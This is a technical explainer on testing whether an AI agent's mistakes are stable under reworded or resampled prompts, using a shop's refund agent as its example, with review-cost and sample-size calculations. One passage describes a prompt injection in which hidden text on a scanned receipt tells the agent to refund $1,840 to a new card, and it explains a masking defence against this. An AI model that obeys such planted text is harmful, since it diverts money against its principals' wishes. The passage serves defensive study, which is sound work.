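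In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025), false facts in the context made models confidently wrong on questions they had mostly answered correctly without them. Agents also tend to trust their tools. In one *AgentAbstain* case, a tool returned a spatially impossible result, and none of the eleven models tested questioned it.

An agent can also misuse a tool the same way every time. *The "I Don't Know" Filter* (2026) describes a program that blocks a function call if five repeated attempts differ too much. When a user asked for the average of a list of decimal numbers, the agent produced a call for a list of whole numbers all five times, so the filter treated the call as reliable.

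### How many mistakes are stable

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) measured how many wrong answers stay the same when the question changes. They drew 200 questions from each of four financial question sets. Three sets were multiple-choice and came from two levels of the chartered financial analyst exam and an exam for market technicians. The fourth, FinQA, requires calculations from financial tables.

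They altered each question in up to ten ways, with three variants of each. The changes included paraphrasing, reordering or relabelling the options, adding irrelevant text and translating the question. One change, negation, reversed the question and so changed the correct answer, which makes it a contrast variant. One model wrote the variants and another checked them, then GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.5 answered them. This produced 23,170 observations, each covering one question and one kind of change.

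For multiple-choice questions, the consistency score was:

> 1 − *H* ÷ ln *n*

*H* is the entropy of the answers and *n* is the number of answers, which is four here (one to the original question and three to its variants). The score is 1 if all the answers match and 0 if they all differ. Zhang and colleagues counted a score of 0.8 or more as high consistency.

| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
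|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| Total | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

About 60% of the wrong answers had high consistency, so a filter that accepted consistent answers would have passed most of the mistakes. But Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that consistency helps predict whether an answer is right. The odds of being wrong were about 8.2 times higher for inconsistent answers than for consistent ones. Consistent answers still accounted for most of the mistakes because they made up 90% of all answers. Keeping only the consistent answers would have cut the error rate by about a third.

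Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 reduced the share of observations that were both consistent and wrong only from 7.2% to 5.05%. This is partly because four answers allow very few different scores. If three match and one differs, the score is 0.59, and the next possible score is 1, so any threshold from 0.6 to 1 selects the same multiple-choice answers. More variants would allow finer thresholds, but a mistake with a perfect score would still pass any threshold.

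Zhang and colleagues also report that 77.7% of the consistent errors gave the same wrong answer on every variant. They take this as evidence that the models have fixed preferences, but the scoring rule may explain the figure. A multiple-choice question can reach 0.8 only if all four answers match, and 942 of the 1,213 consistent errors, also 77.7%, came from the multiple-choice sets. The other 271 came from FinQA, where the answers may have differed only slightly, for example in rounding.

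The share of mistakes that were consistent varied from 48% on the easier analyst exam to 83% on FinQA. These percentages are less precise than they would be with 23,170 independent observations. There were only 800 questions, so many of the 1,213 consistent errors must be the same mistake recorded under several kinds of change. Exam questions also differ from refund decisions, so a shop can't assume that 60% of its agent's mistakes will be stable.

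### Agreement when nothing changes

Ding's audit, which includes the option-order test described earlier, mainly examined resampling. In a graduate computer science course, 53 experimenters asked three sizes of GPT-4.1 hard science and competition mathematics questions, 50 times each, for a total of 265,000 answers. Agreement among the 50 answers only weakly predicted whether the most common one was right, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

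The largest model gave the most consistent answers, but its consistency had the weakest correlation with accuracy. On the science questions, at least 80% of its answers matched in 77% of the results. The most common answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement results and in 52% of all results, so high agreement barely reduced the chance of error. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the share of GPT-4.1 mini's high-agreement answers that were wrong from 39% to 28%.

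Chance in sampling doesn't fully explain many of these mistakes. For 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every experimenter who tested it, even though they had written their own prompts. A few of those questions may have faulty answer keys, and some of the agreement came from the positions of the answer options. The experimenters didn't record the exact model versions, but Ding later reran 48 questions with recorded versions and again found that GPT-4.1 gave more consistent answers than the smaller model but was no more accurate.

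In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called a mistake self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's wrong default answer. On trivia and science questions, a score based on disagreement among samples had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for detecting mistakes that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones.

The low figures follow from the definition, since identical answers contain no disagreement to measure. Some are worse than chance because correct answers sometimes vary. Other methods also struggled, which is the more useful finding. When the models judged their own answers, the AUROC for self-consistent mistakes was between 0.53 and 0.75. The best methods used a small classifier trained on the model's internal numbers, which a shop using a commercial model usually can't see.

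### What reasoning does to mistakes

Better models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining ones may be stable. Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer mistakes that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent mistakes, or slightly more.

Mehta's agents show a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate of the four, made 61% of its errors on questions where its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions. The less accurate Llama 3.1 70B made 25% of its errors on such questions. Some of these errors came from strict marking, such as rejecting "Kelly Osbourne" because the expected answer was "Kelly Lee Osbourne".

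In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested whether reasoning makes mistakes more stable by comparing the same models with and without written reasoning. Comparing different models wouldn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because they differ in many ways besides accuracy. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B can each answer in both modes using the same parameters. Each model answered every problem in five test sets eight times in each mode.

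Althoubi measured the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem would match:

> *C* = Σ *nₐ*(*nₐ* − 1) ÷ [*n*(*n* − 1)]

Here *n* is the number of wrong answers to a problem and *nₐ* is how many of them gave the answer *a*. If five answers are wrong and four of those are identical, *C* is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6. *C* rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons (two models on five test sets). The table shows three of the results for Qwen3-32B.

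| Questions | *C* without reasoning | *C* with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| Hard science (GPQA Diamond) | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| Mixed subjects, ten options (MMLU-Pro) | 0.590 | 0.771 |

When Althoubi looked only at problems that models often got wrong both with and without reasoning, the mistakes were still more alike with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough data. This restriction helps account for problem difficulty, because the reasoning versions made fewer mistakes and those that remained may have come from harder problems.

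Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight answers were right, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%. The two effects roughly cancelled out for majority voting, which captured about a quarter of the possible improvement on MATH-500 with or without reasoning. The effects matter separately for a probe, because reasoning can reduce the number of mistakes and still make the probe less useful. Suppose the shop's agent makes 100 wrong refund decisions per 1,000 without reasoning, and half of them are stable. With reasoning, it makes 40, of which 28 are stable. The number of stable mistakes falls from 50 to 28, but the share of mistakes that a probe could catch falls from 50% to 30%.

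These numbers are invented, and Althoubi tested repeated questions, not reworded ones, so the experiment can't show how much less useful a stability probe becomes when an agent reasons.

### Mistakes that several models share

Asking a second model may reveal a stable error, but only if the second model doesn't make the same error. The evidence on how often two models make the same mistakes varies widely.

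Tan and colleagues found little overlap between two models' consistent mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B got consistently wrong. Zhang and colleagues found much more overlap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Both models were consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 shared items, about 3.5 times the 45 expected if their mistakes were independent. These counts imply that the models shared at least roughly a third of their consistent errors.

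Newer and better models may make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models agreed on wrong answers more often when both were accurate, or when they came from the same company. The two measurements also differ, because Tan and colleagues required both models to give the same wrong answer, whereas the 159 items seem to include any that both models consistently got wrong.

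Some apparent shared mistakes may be errors in the official labels. *Taxi* (2026) describes four agents that judged whether reported security flaws in software were real. All four were wrong on 574 of 2,737 reports, when about 120 would be expected if their mistakes were independent. But 265 of the 574 came from a single project, where the official labels rejected most reports even though the code the agents cited looked vulnerable. Without that project, all four were still wrong on 309 reports, nearly five times the expected number.

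Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models will both accept a false claim:

> *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Each *p* is one model's chance of accepting a false claim, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, 1% of false claims pass both models. With a correlation of 0.36, 4.2% do. Switching to a second model from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26 and that share to 3.3%. Choosing a second model that accepts only 5% of false claims would lower the share to 2.9%, with the correlation still at 0.36.

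The correlations in this example come from Gorbett and colleagues' tests of 15 open models, which used classifiers that took the models' internal numbers as input. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, shared errors were slightly more common between models from different families. A shop choosing a second model should therefore care more about its accuracy on refunds than about which company made it.

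Adding more models has limited value for the same reason. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. The effective number of independent votes is:

> *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

Nine judges (*k* = 9) with an average error correlation *r* of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges can't raise that number above 1 ÷ *r*, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

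*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3% on legal questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't show which one. A shop has good reason to review a refund when a second model disagrees with the first, but agreement is weaker evidence that the refund is correct, particularly if both models read the same false delivery date.

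### When an unchanged action is the warning

Detecting planted instructions calls for almost the opposite of a stability probe. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that hides the user's request and treats it as a warning sign if the agent still proposes the same tool call.

An agent's actions normally depend on the user's request, but if planted text takes control of the agent, they depend mainly on that text. The program therefore runs the agent a second time with the same tool results, but replaces the user's request with a neutral task that normally needs no tools. If a tool call from the first run closely matches one from the second, the program raises an alarm.

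Suppose the shop's manager asks the agent to summarise the day's complaints. A scanned receipt contains a hidden instruction to refund $1,840 to a new card, and the agent proposes the refund. A stability probe could reword the manager's request ten times and get the same refund each time. If the program hides the request from the agent and it still proposes the refund, the proposal probably came from the receipt.

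Zhu and colleagues had to allow for differences in timing, because the agent may obey the hidden text immediately in the masked run but only after finishing the summary in the real run. The program therefore keeps a list of all tool calls from the masked run and compares each new call in the real run with the whole list. A call that appears only in the masked run doesn't raise an alarm, because the hidden text may not have influenced the real run.

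The masked request works like a contrast variant. The user's request should be decisive, so removing it should change the action. The same check would probably miss a false delivery date, since a date contains no instruction for the agent to follow once the request is gone.

### Checks that can reach stable errors

A check can catch a stable error only if it uses something other than the agent's judgement of the same context. For a false fact, the simplest approach is to look the fact up again. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) tested this with 24 data questions, altering the tool results so that the agent's first answer was always wrong. The agent then reviewed its work from the saved transcript, twice per question. It reached the right answer in 47 of 48 reviews when the new lookup returned correct data, and in none when the new data contained the same error. When the agent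 started again without the transcript, it was right 48 times with correct data and never with the repeated error.

The saved transcript did little harm once the agent had new, correct data. For order 7731, the program should get the delivery date from the courier, because rereading the shop's order record would return the same wrong date. Tao and Yin used small tables and supplied exactly the data needed, so a real agent may not recover as reliably.

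Deterministic rules can catch an agent's misreading of a policy, because code applies them the same way however the agent interprets the text. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to turn written policies into such rules, then checked every proposed tool call with ordinary code. The share of record-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in simulated airline customer service, and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. The code takes its facts from tool results and the user's messages, not from the agent's claims, so an agent can't satisfy a rule by wrongly stating that a customer has a receipt.

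Rules can also contain stable errors. The model turned the instruction to authenticate a user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool for unauthenticated users, including the two needed to authenticate them. Yu and colleagues used further automatic checks to repair or reject 37% of the proposed airline rules. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a stricter system that uses Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that the checking program applies its rules as defined. In customer-service tests, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the system and none with it. The proof can't show that the rules correctly express the shop's policy.

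A rule can also limit the damage from planted text without detecting the text. In simulated banking, Yu and colleagues allowed payments only to recipients named by the user or listed in the transaction history. No payments reached the attacker's account in 288 tests, although in eight the agent sent the planted payment to someone already in the history. For the shop, a rule that refunds go only to the original card would block the transfer requested in the hidden receipt text, however firmly the agent proposed it.

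False beliefs are the hardest to find, because the shop may not know that the agent holds them. The shop can look for them by asking about a claim and its opposite in separate copies: "A leak from a new espresso machine counts as a fault" and "A leak from a new espresso machine does not count as a fault." An agent that accepts both must be wrong about one, and the shop can see the contradiction without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues used this method on pairs of models. After they corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. The method can't detect an agent that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its answers are consistent.

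To test a belief like that, the shop needs evidence from outside the model. The manufacturer's guide may explain whether a new machine should leak, and a technician can look at a photo or inspect the machine. These checks take longer than ten model calls, but they can show that a refund decision is wrong even when every variant supports it.

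## Testing the probe and choosing its threshold

A technician's report on the leak may arrive weeks after the refund, too late to prevent a mistake, but the shop can still use it to test the probe because it shows whether the agent decided correctly. The program restores the frozen state of each past decision, runs the variants as though the refund were still pending, and compares the flips with what the shop has since learned.

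### Labelling past decisions

The test needs a random sample of past decisions. For each one, somebody who hasn't seen the agent's choice or the flip rate should write down the correct action, or actions if more than one was acceptable. Recording the action is better than marking the old decision right or wrong, because the shop can reuse the label to grade a new model that decides differently.

A sample made up of known mistakes would be misleading, because customers complain when the agent wrongly refuses a refund but rarely report one they weren't owed. The sample would therefore contain few wrongly granted refunds, and the shop wouldn't learn whether the probe catches them.

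People also disagree about labels. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), Liao, Huang and colleagues labelled which pieces of text could properly influence an agent's action. When three outside researchers relabelled a sample, their consensus matched only 78.9% of the original labels.

Even a small error rate in the labels matters when the agent is usually right. Suppose 100 of 10,000 decisions are wrong and the labeller misjudges 2% of all cases. The labeller will mark 98 of the wrong decisions as mistakes, along with 198 of the right ones. About two-thirds of the recorded mistakes will then be correct decisions, so a second person should check every recorded mistake.

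### Repeating the question unchanged

As a control, the shop can mix unchanged copies of the question in with the variants. Answers to these copies should flip no more often than the model's randomness would cause, and the shop can measure that randomness by repeating the agent's original step. If the agent proposes the same refund in 98% of those repeats, but the unchanged copies return it only 85% of the time, something in the probe is altering the answers. The frozen state may lack a tool result, the probe may be using another model version, or the parser may be misreading replies.

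### Changing a decisive fact

The other control is a set of contrast variants, whose correct answers differ from the original's. An agent that refunds everybody will fail them.

| Changed fact in order 7731 | Correct next step |
|---|---|
| The machine arrived 41 days ago | Decline the refund |
| The customer hasn't attached a receipt | Ask for a receipt |
| The machine works, but she dislikes the colour | Decline the refund |

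The agent has to choose the new correct action, since switching from "refund" to another wrong action is no better than ignoring the change.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposed this kind of test for language models. Experts make small edits to a test question that change its correct answer, then check whether the model's answer changes too. They can write only a few of the possible edits, so a good result is only an upper limit on how well the model follows the facts. For example, an agent that notices a late delivery date may still overlook a missing receipt.

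Models can fail these tests badly. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) changed single words in 50 programming problems, for example asking for the minimum instead of the maximum. Only 54% of the models' programs stopped passing the original problems' tests, so the rest apparently still solved the old problem. The 54% may overstate how often the models followed the new wording, because broken programs also failed the tests. But the problems came from a popular practice site, so the models had probably seen the original solutions, which may have made them more likely to miss the change. Models newer than the 2025 ones tested may do better.

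When the researchers replaced each function's descriptive name with a neutral one, the share of programs that changed rose to about two-thirds. The models had apparently been inferring the old task from the old name. A contrast variant therefore has to change the fact everywhere it appears. For example, if a shop changes the delivery date to 41 days ago, it also has to change "eligible for refund: yes" elsewhere in the order record.

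Removing a fact and contradicting it are separate tests. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tried both on three agents built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash. In 43 cases that called for a single action, they made one decisive record unavailable. The agents acted 37 to 45 percentage points less often, but still acted in about half of the runs. In 22 of the cases, the researchers instead changed a field so that it ruled the action out, and the rate of acting fell by 54.5 to 70 points. An agent that declines a refund on day 41 might therefore still pay one when the delivery date is missing.

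The same study also supports testing contrast variants by re-running the agent. On one set of cases, three of the systems tested judged a proposed action correctly at least 95% of the time, but they handled at most 52% of the same cases correctly when they had to gather the evidence and act.

A contrast variant can also keep a statement the same and change its source. The agent should act on an instruction to send refunds to a new card if it comes from the shop's current policy, but not if it comes from an outside note. Liao and colleagues changed only the label that marked a statement as trusted or untrusted. Changing the label altered what open models did in 5.4% of cases when the statement competed with the correct action, and in 1.7% when the statement supported it. Competing statements labelled untrusted still made the models less likely to choose the correct action, but had a smaller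 effect than those labelled trusted.

A contrast variant also changes the wording, so some of its flips may come from the wording rather than the changed fact. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found in *Compared to What?* that swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed DeepSeek-R1's answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing one sentence changed it 14.1% of the time, so the data gave no good evidence that gender mattered. When they added a similar comparison to an earlier medical study, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant.

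Yang and colleagues made their main comparison fair by using paraphrases that changed about the same share of the text as the targeted edit. A shop can do the same. If changing 24 days to 41 turns 60% of refunds into refusals, but a harmless rewording of similar size turns 50% into refusals, the delivery date accounts for only about 10 percentage points.

### What the probe catches

The financial study by Zhang and colleagues provides the counts needed for a full calculation. Their test amounts to a probe with three variants that flags a multiple-choice answer if any variant changes it.

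| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers flagged | 801 ÷ (801 + 1,213) | 39.8% |
| Share of right answers flagged | 1,577 ÷ (1,577 + 19,579) | 7.5% |
| Chance that a flagged answer is wrong | 801 ÷ (801 + 1,577) | 33.7% |
| Chance that a passed answer is wrong | 1,213 ÷ (1,213 + 19,579) | 5.8% |

The shares of wrong and right answers flagged describe the probe itself. The chance that a flagged or passed answer is wrong also depends on how often the model makes mistakes, which was 8.7% of the time here. A refund agent might be wrong only 1% of the time. If the probe still flags 39.8% of wrong decisions and 7.5% of right ones, 100,000 decisions would divide like this:

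| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 7,380 | 91,620 | 99,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 398 | 602 | 1,000 |

Now only 5.1% of flagged decisions and 0.65% of passed ones are wrong. A reviewer who used to find a mistake in every third flagged case would find one in about every twenty. The real result could be worse, because a larger share of a more accurate model's errors tends to be stable, and the probe would then catch less than 39.8% of errors.

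### When a review pays for itself

A person should review a decision if the expected saving is greater than the cost. Let *p* be the chance that the decision is wrong, *c* the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer catches, *L* the loss from a wrong decision and *r* the cost of a review. On average, a review prevents a loss of *p* × *c* × *L*, so it is worthwhile when:

> *p* × *c* × *L* > *r*

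Dividing both sides by *p* × *c* gives the smallest loss that justifies a review, *r* ÷ (*p* × *c*). If a review costs $20 and the reviewer catches 80% of mistakes, this loss is $25 ÷ *p*.

| Agent's error rate | Review a flagged decision if the loss exceeds | Review a passed decision if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 8.7% | $74 | $429 |
| 1% | $489 | $3,830 |

The probe affects what the shop should do only when the possible loss lies between a row's two figures. Below the lower figure, even a flagged decision isn't worth reviewing. Above the higher one, a person should review the decision whatever the probe finds, so the shop can skip the probe's ten model calls.

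Suppose a wrong refund of the espresso machine would cost the shop the full $1,840. If the agent is wrong 8.7% of the time, somebody should review the refund even if every variant agrees. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, somebody should review the refund only if the probe flags it. Reviewing a flagged refund then saves about $75 on average, while reviewing a passed one saves less than $10, and each review costs $20. About 7.8% of decisions are flagged, so the probe is worth roughly $4.30 per $1,840 refund, before subtracting the cost of running it.

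The probe matters only within a limited range of stakes. In the financial study, the odds of a mistake were 8.2 times higher for unstable answers than for stable ones. With that ratio, the highest stakes in the range can never be more than 8.2 times the lowest, whatever the agent's error rate. A probe that better separated right decisions from wrong ones would be useful over a wider range.

The loss should include only what a review could prevent, and the cost of review should include the customer's wait as well as the reviewer's time. Reviewers also make mistakes. If the reviewer overturns 1% of correct refunds and each mistake costs the shop another $1,840, the average saving from a flagged refund falls from $75 to about $58. The shop can measure how often reviewers approve wrong refunds and overturn correct ones by mixing cases with known answers into the queue.

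### Choosing a threshold

The same rule sets the threshold. The shop groups its past decisions by the number of flips, finds the error rate in each group and calculates the loss above which a review pays. Here is an invented result for 2,000 decisions, using the same reviewer:

| Flips out of 10 | Decisions | Wrong | Error rate | Review if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 30 | 2% | $1,250 |
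| 1–2 | 300 | 15 | 5% | $500 |
| 3–5 | 120 | 15 | 12.5% | $200 |
| 6–10 | 80 | 20 | 25% | $100 |

The threshold depends on the amount at stake. A person should review a $300 refund if at least three variants flip, an $800 refund if any variant flips, and a $1,840 refund even if none do. An $80 refund doesn't justify a review, however many variants flip. A single threshold would send too many small refunds to review and miss too many mistakes on large ones.

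The figures for small groups are rough. With 15 mistakes in 120 decisions, the true error rate could plausibly be between 7% and 20%, so the right limit could be between about $130 and $350 rather than $200. The shop should use a few broad groups and merge neighbouring ones if the error rate doesn't rise with the number of flips.

A threshold also tends to look best on the cases used to choose it, so the shop should choose it on one part of the sample and report results from the rest. When Wang and Zhang compared uncertainty scores, they used 50 questions for tuning and tested the methods on 500 others.

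### How many labelled cases

Suppose the shop labels 300 passed decisions and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the shop can be 95% confident that the error rate among passed decisions is below about 1%.

For this calculation, medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that if a harmful effect doesn't occur in any of *n* patients, the upper limit for its rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates that showing an error rate below 0.1% takes about 2,995 cases without a mistake.

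The 300 decisions must be a random sample of those that passed, and any mistake among them raises the limit:

| Mistakes in 300 passed decisions | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

A good probe will often fail a test that allows no mistakes. If the true error rate among passed decisions is 0.65%, as in the example with the 1% error rate, the chance of finding no mistakes in 300 of them is about 14%. A shop that wants to show that its rate is below 1% should plan for well over 300 cases.

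A team needs even more test decisions if it wants a separate guarantee for each kind of decision. To be 95% sure that the mistake rate among passed decisions is below 1% for all five kinds, it can allow each guarantee a 1% chance of being wrong instead of 5%. Each kind then needs 459 passed decisions without a mistake.

The share of mistakes the probe catches is harder to measure, because only wrong decisions count towards it. With 50 wrong decisions and a catch rate of 40%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time makes 50 mistakes in about 5,000 decisions, and labelling all 5,000 at $20 each would cost $100,000.

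The shop can save money on labeling by sampling flagged and passed decisions separately, then scaling up the results. Suppose the probe flags 778 of 10,000 decisions and passes 9,222. The shop labels 300 of the flagged decisions and finds 15 wrong, which suggests about 39 mistakes among all 778. It labels 600 of the passed decisions and finds four wrong, which suggests about 61 among all 9,222. These 900 labels therefore suggest that the probe passed about 61% of the mistakes.

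That estimate is uncertain because it relies heavily on the four mistakes found among passed decisions. Allowing for chance in that count alone, the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%.

All of these calculations assume that the cases are independent. Ten variants of one refund count as one case, and the shop may learn little more from a hundred refunds affected by the same misread rule than from one of them. Liao and colleagues allowed for this by keeping all results from the same task together when they calculated margins of error. The shop can do the same with refunds that share a product or a policy rule.

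### Comparing with plain resampling

The test should also show whether rewording and reordering are worth the extra work compared with asking the same question ten times, which requires no variants or checks on their meaning. For a fair comparison, both methods need the same total budget, including the tokens used to write and check variants.

Extra computation can make a complicated method look better than it is. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested two methods in which a model reviews and revises its own work, using models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Both did worse than plain repeated sampling with the same number of tokens.

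In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared ways to use 12 calls per question. On trivia questions, asking GPT-3.5 one wording 12 times gave an AUROC of 0.835, while asking four wordings three times each gave 0.874. For the base version of Llama 2, the same change raised the AUROC only from 0.875 to 0.881. These models are old, but the comparison is a good design for a shop to copy.

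Wang and Zhang's newer comparison used five answers per question for each method. Gao and colleagues' rewording method had an average AUROC of 0.776 across four models and three sets of questions. Methods that repeated the same question averaged between 0.761 and 0.783, so rewording had no clear advantage overall. With GPT-5-mini, rewording beat all nine of those methods on two sets of questions but only four on the third. The shop can't tell from results for other models and questions which method will work better for its refunds.

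The shop can run both methods on the same labelled cases, set their thresholds so that each flags the same number of decisions, and count the mistakes each one catches. Suppose the variants catch six mistakes that the repeats miss, and the repeats catch two that the variants miss. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time. The shop would need test cases containing more mistakes to choose between the methods on accuracy. Until then, the simpler method is a reasonable choice.

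### When to repeat the test

A threshold chosen for one model may not suit another. In Mehta's tests of repeated runs, the best warning sign for Gemini 3 Pro was taking more than four different sequences of actions. For the other three models it was the entropy of their answers, with a threshold of 1.5 for Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5 and 0.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a shop switched from GPT-5 to Claude and kept the old threshold, it would probably flag too few decisions. Flagged answers were also wrong much more often for Gemini (72%) than for Claude (24%).

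Changing the software around a model can matter as much as changing the model. Lin and colleagues ran each of five models in two agent programs on the same 570 cases. GLM-5.2's success rate was 6.8 percentage points lower in one program than in the other. Qwen3.8-Flash's rates differed by only 2.8 points, but its results differed on 134 cases, with 75 successes only in one program and 59 only in the other. Similar average success rates therefore don't guarantee similar decisions, although some of these differences were probably due to chance, since each result came from just three runs.

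The shop should therefore repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the instructions, the tools or the program that runs the agent. It can reuse the old cases and labels as long as the policy is the same. If the refund period drops from 30 days to 14, for example, the shop must relabel the affected cases and rewrite the contrast variants. Providers can update a hosted model without changing its name, so it makes sense to run a few dozen saved cases every month.

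### What to report

Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring stable errors on a small labelled sample before relying on consistency in a new field. They also propose reporting the error rate among accepted answers and the share of mistakes that were consistent. For a stability probe, a useful report would contain:

- **The error rate among passed decisions**, with its upper limit.
- **The share of errors passed**, which can be high even when the error rate among passed decisions is low.
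- **The share of right decisions flagged**, which determines how much unnecessary work reviewers get.
- **Results by kind of variant**, with unchanged repeats and contrast variants listed separately.
- **The conditions of the test**: the number of labelled decisions and mistakes, the agent's overall error rate, the model version, the threshold, the date, and the result of resampling at equal cost.

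An average over all kinds of variant can hide a large difference between models. Across the study's ten kinds of variant, stable errors made up an average of 5.2% of GPT-5.5's results and 5.4% of Claude Opus 4.5's. But on variants that reversed the question, they made up 6.3% of GPT-5.5's results and 0.2% of Claude's.

Kinds of perturbation can be compared fairly only if they are all tested on the same cases. Irrelevant text had the highest average rate of stable errors, at 9.7% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for Claude. The published counts imply that all 67 of those errors came from FinQA, the set of calculations from financial tables, which had the highest rate of stable errors overall. The high rates for irrelevant text may therefore be due mostly to the questions. A shop that tests rewordings on simple refunds and reordering on disputed ones would have the same problem.

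## What to do when the answers split

A flagged refund still needs a decision, and the customer is waiting for it. Suppose the agent proposed refunding order 7731, and ten variants returned "refund" six times and "pass the case to a person" four times. The program could respond in several ways:

| Response | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Take the majority action | Mistakes are cheap and easy to undo | Repeats any mistake that most variants share |
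| Ask a model to judge between the actions | Two or more plausible actions are close | May overrule a sound majority |
| Fetch a missing fact | The fact is in a record the program can read | The record may be wrong |
| Ask the customer | Only she knows the answer | She may reply late or not at all |
| Take a reversible step first | The step is useful whichever action turns out to be right | Postpones the decision |
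| Pass the case to a person | The possible loss justifies the cost of a review | Costs staff time and makes the customer wait |
| Do nothing for now | New information will arrive soon | The customer still has a leaking machine |

If the program can find the cause of the split, the cause often determines which response to choose. The shop can also combine responses, for example by sending a return label while a person reads the case.

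### What waiting costs

Holding a refund has risks even though no money leaves the shop. The customer may dispute the charge with her bank, or write again and take up an employee's time. Delay can also change the answer. Her machine arrived 24 days ago, so if the case sits in a queue for a week, an agent that counts the days again will find 31 and decline the refund. The shop should judge the case by the date she wrote.

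Every held decision therefore needs a deadline and a default. The shop might pay an ordinary refund to the original card if nobody has looked at it within two days, but it should never pay a refund to a new card by default.

A reversible step can shorten the wait. The program could schedule the refund for the next morning, so a person can still cancel it, and tell the customer that the shop is processing her request. If the message promises her the money, the step is no longer really reversible.

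### Voting and judging

Lee and colleagues tested majority votes and a judging model on agents that operate websites. At each step, the open model gpt-oss-120b proposed several actions, and the program either took the most common one or had the same model choose one in a separate call. They used 165 tasks from WebArena-Lite, where code checks the results, and 300 longer tasks from Online-Mind2Web, where a model does.

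| Method | WebArena-Lite: success | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web: success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| Vote among 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| Vote among 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| Vote among 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |
| Judge at every step, 5 proposals | 42.8% | 442,000 | 27.4% | 960,000 |
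| Judge at contested steps only, 5 proposals | 47.9% | 405,000 | 32.0% | 922,000 |

Voting helped a little on the first benchmark, but the gains leveled off. On the second, it did more harm as the number of proposals grew, probably because different phrasings split the vote.

The judge did better on average, but it sometimes overruled strong agreement. In one task, the agent had to find meat substitutes in an online grocery shop. Nine of ten proposals were to scroll down, which was right because the category was further down the page. The judge chose to click "Pantry Staples", and the agent failed the task. Across 495 runs, agents succeeded 46.9% of the time when the judge never overruled a clear majority, 36.6% when it did so once and 29.6% when it did so at least twice. These figures probably overstate the harm, because long or difficult tasks fail more often and also give the judge more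 chances to overrule a majority.

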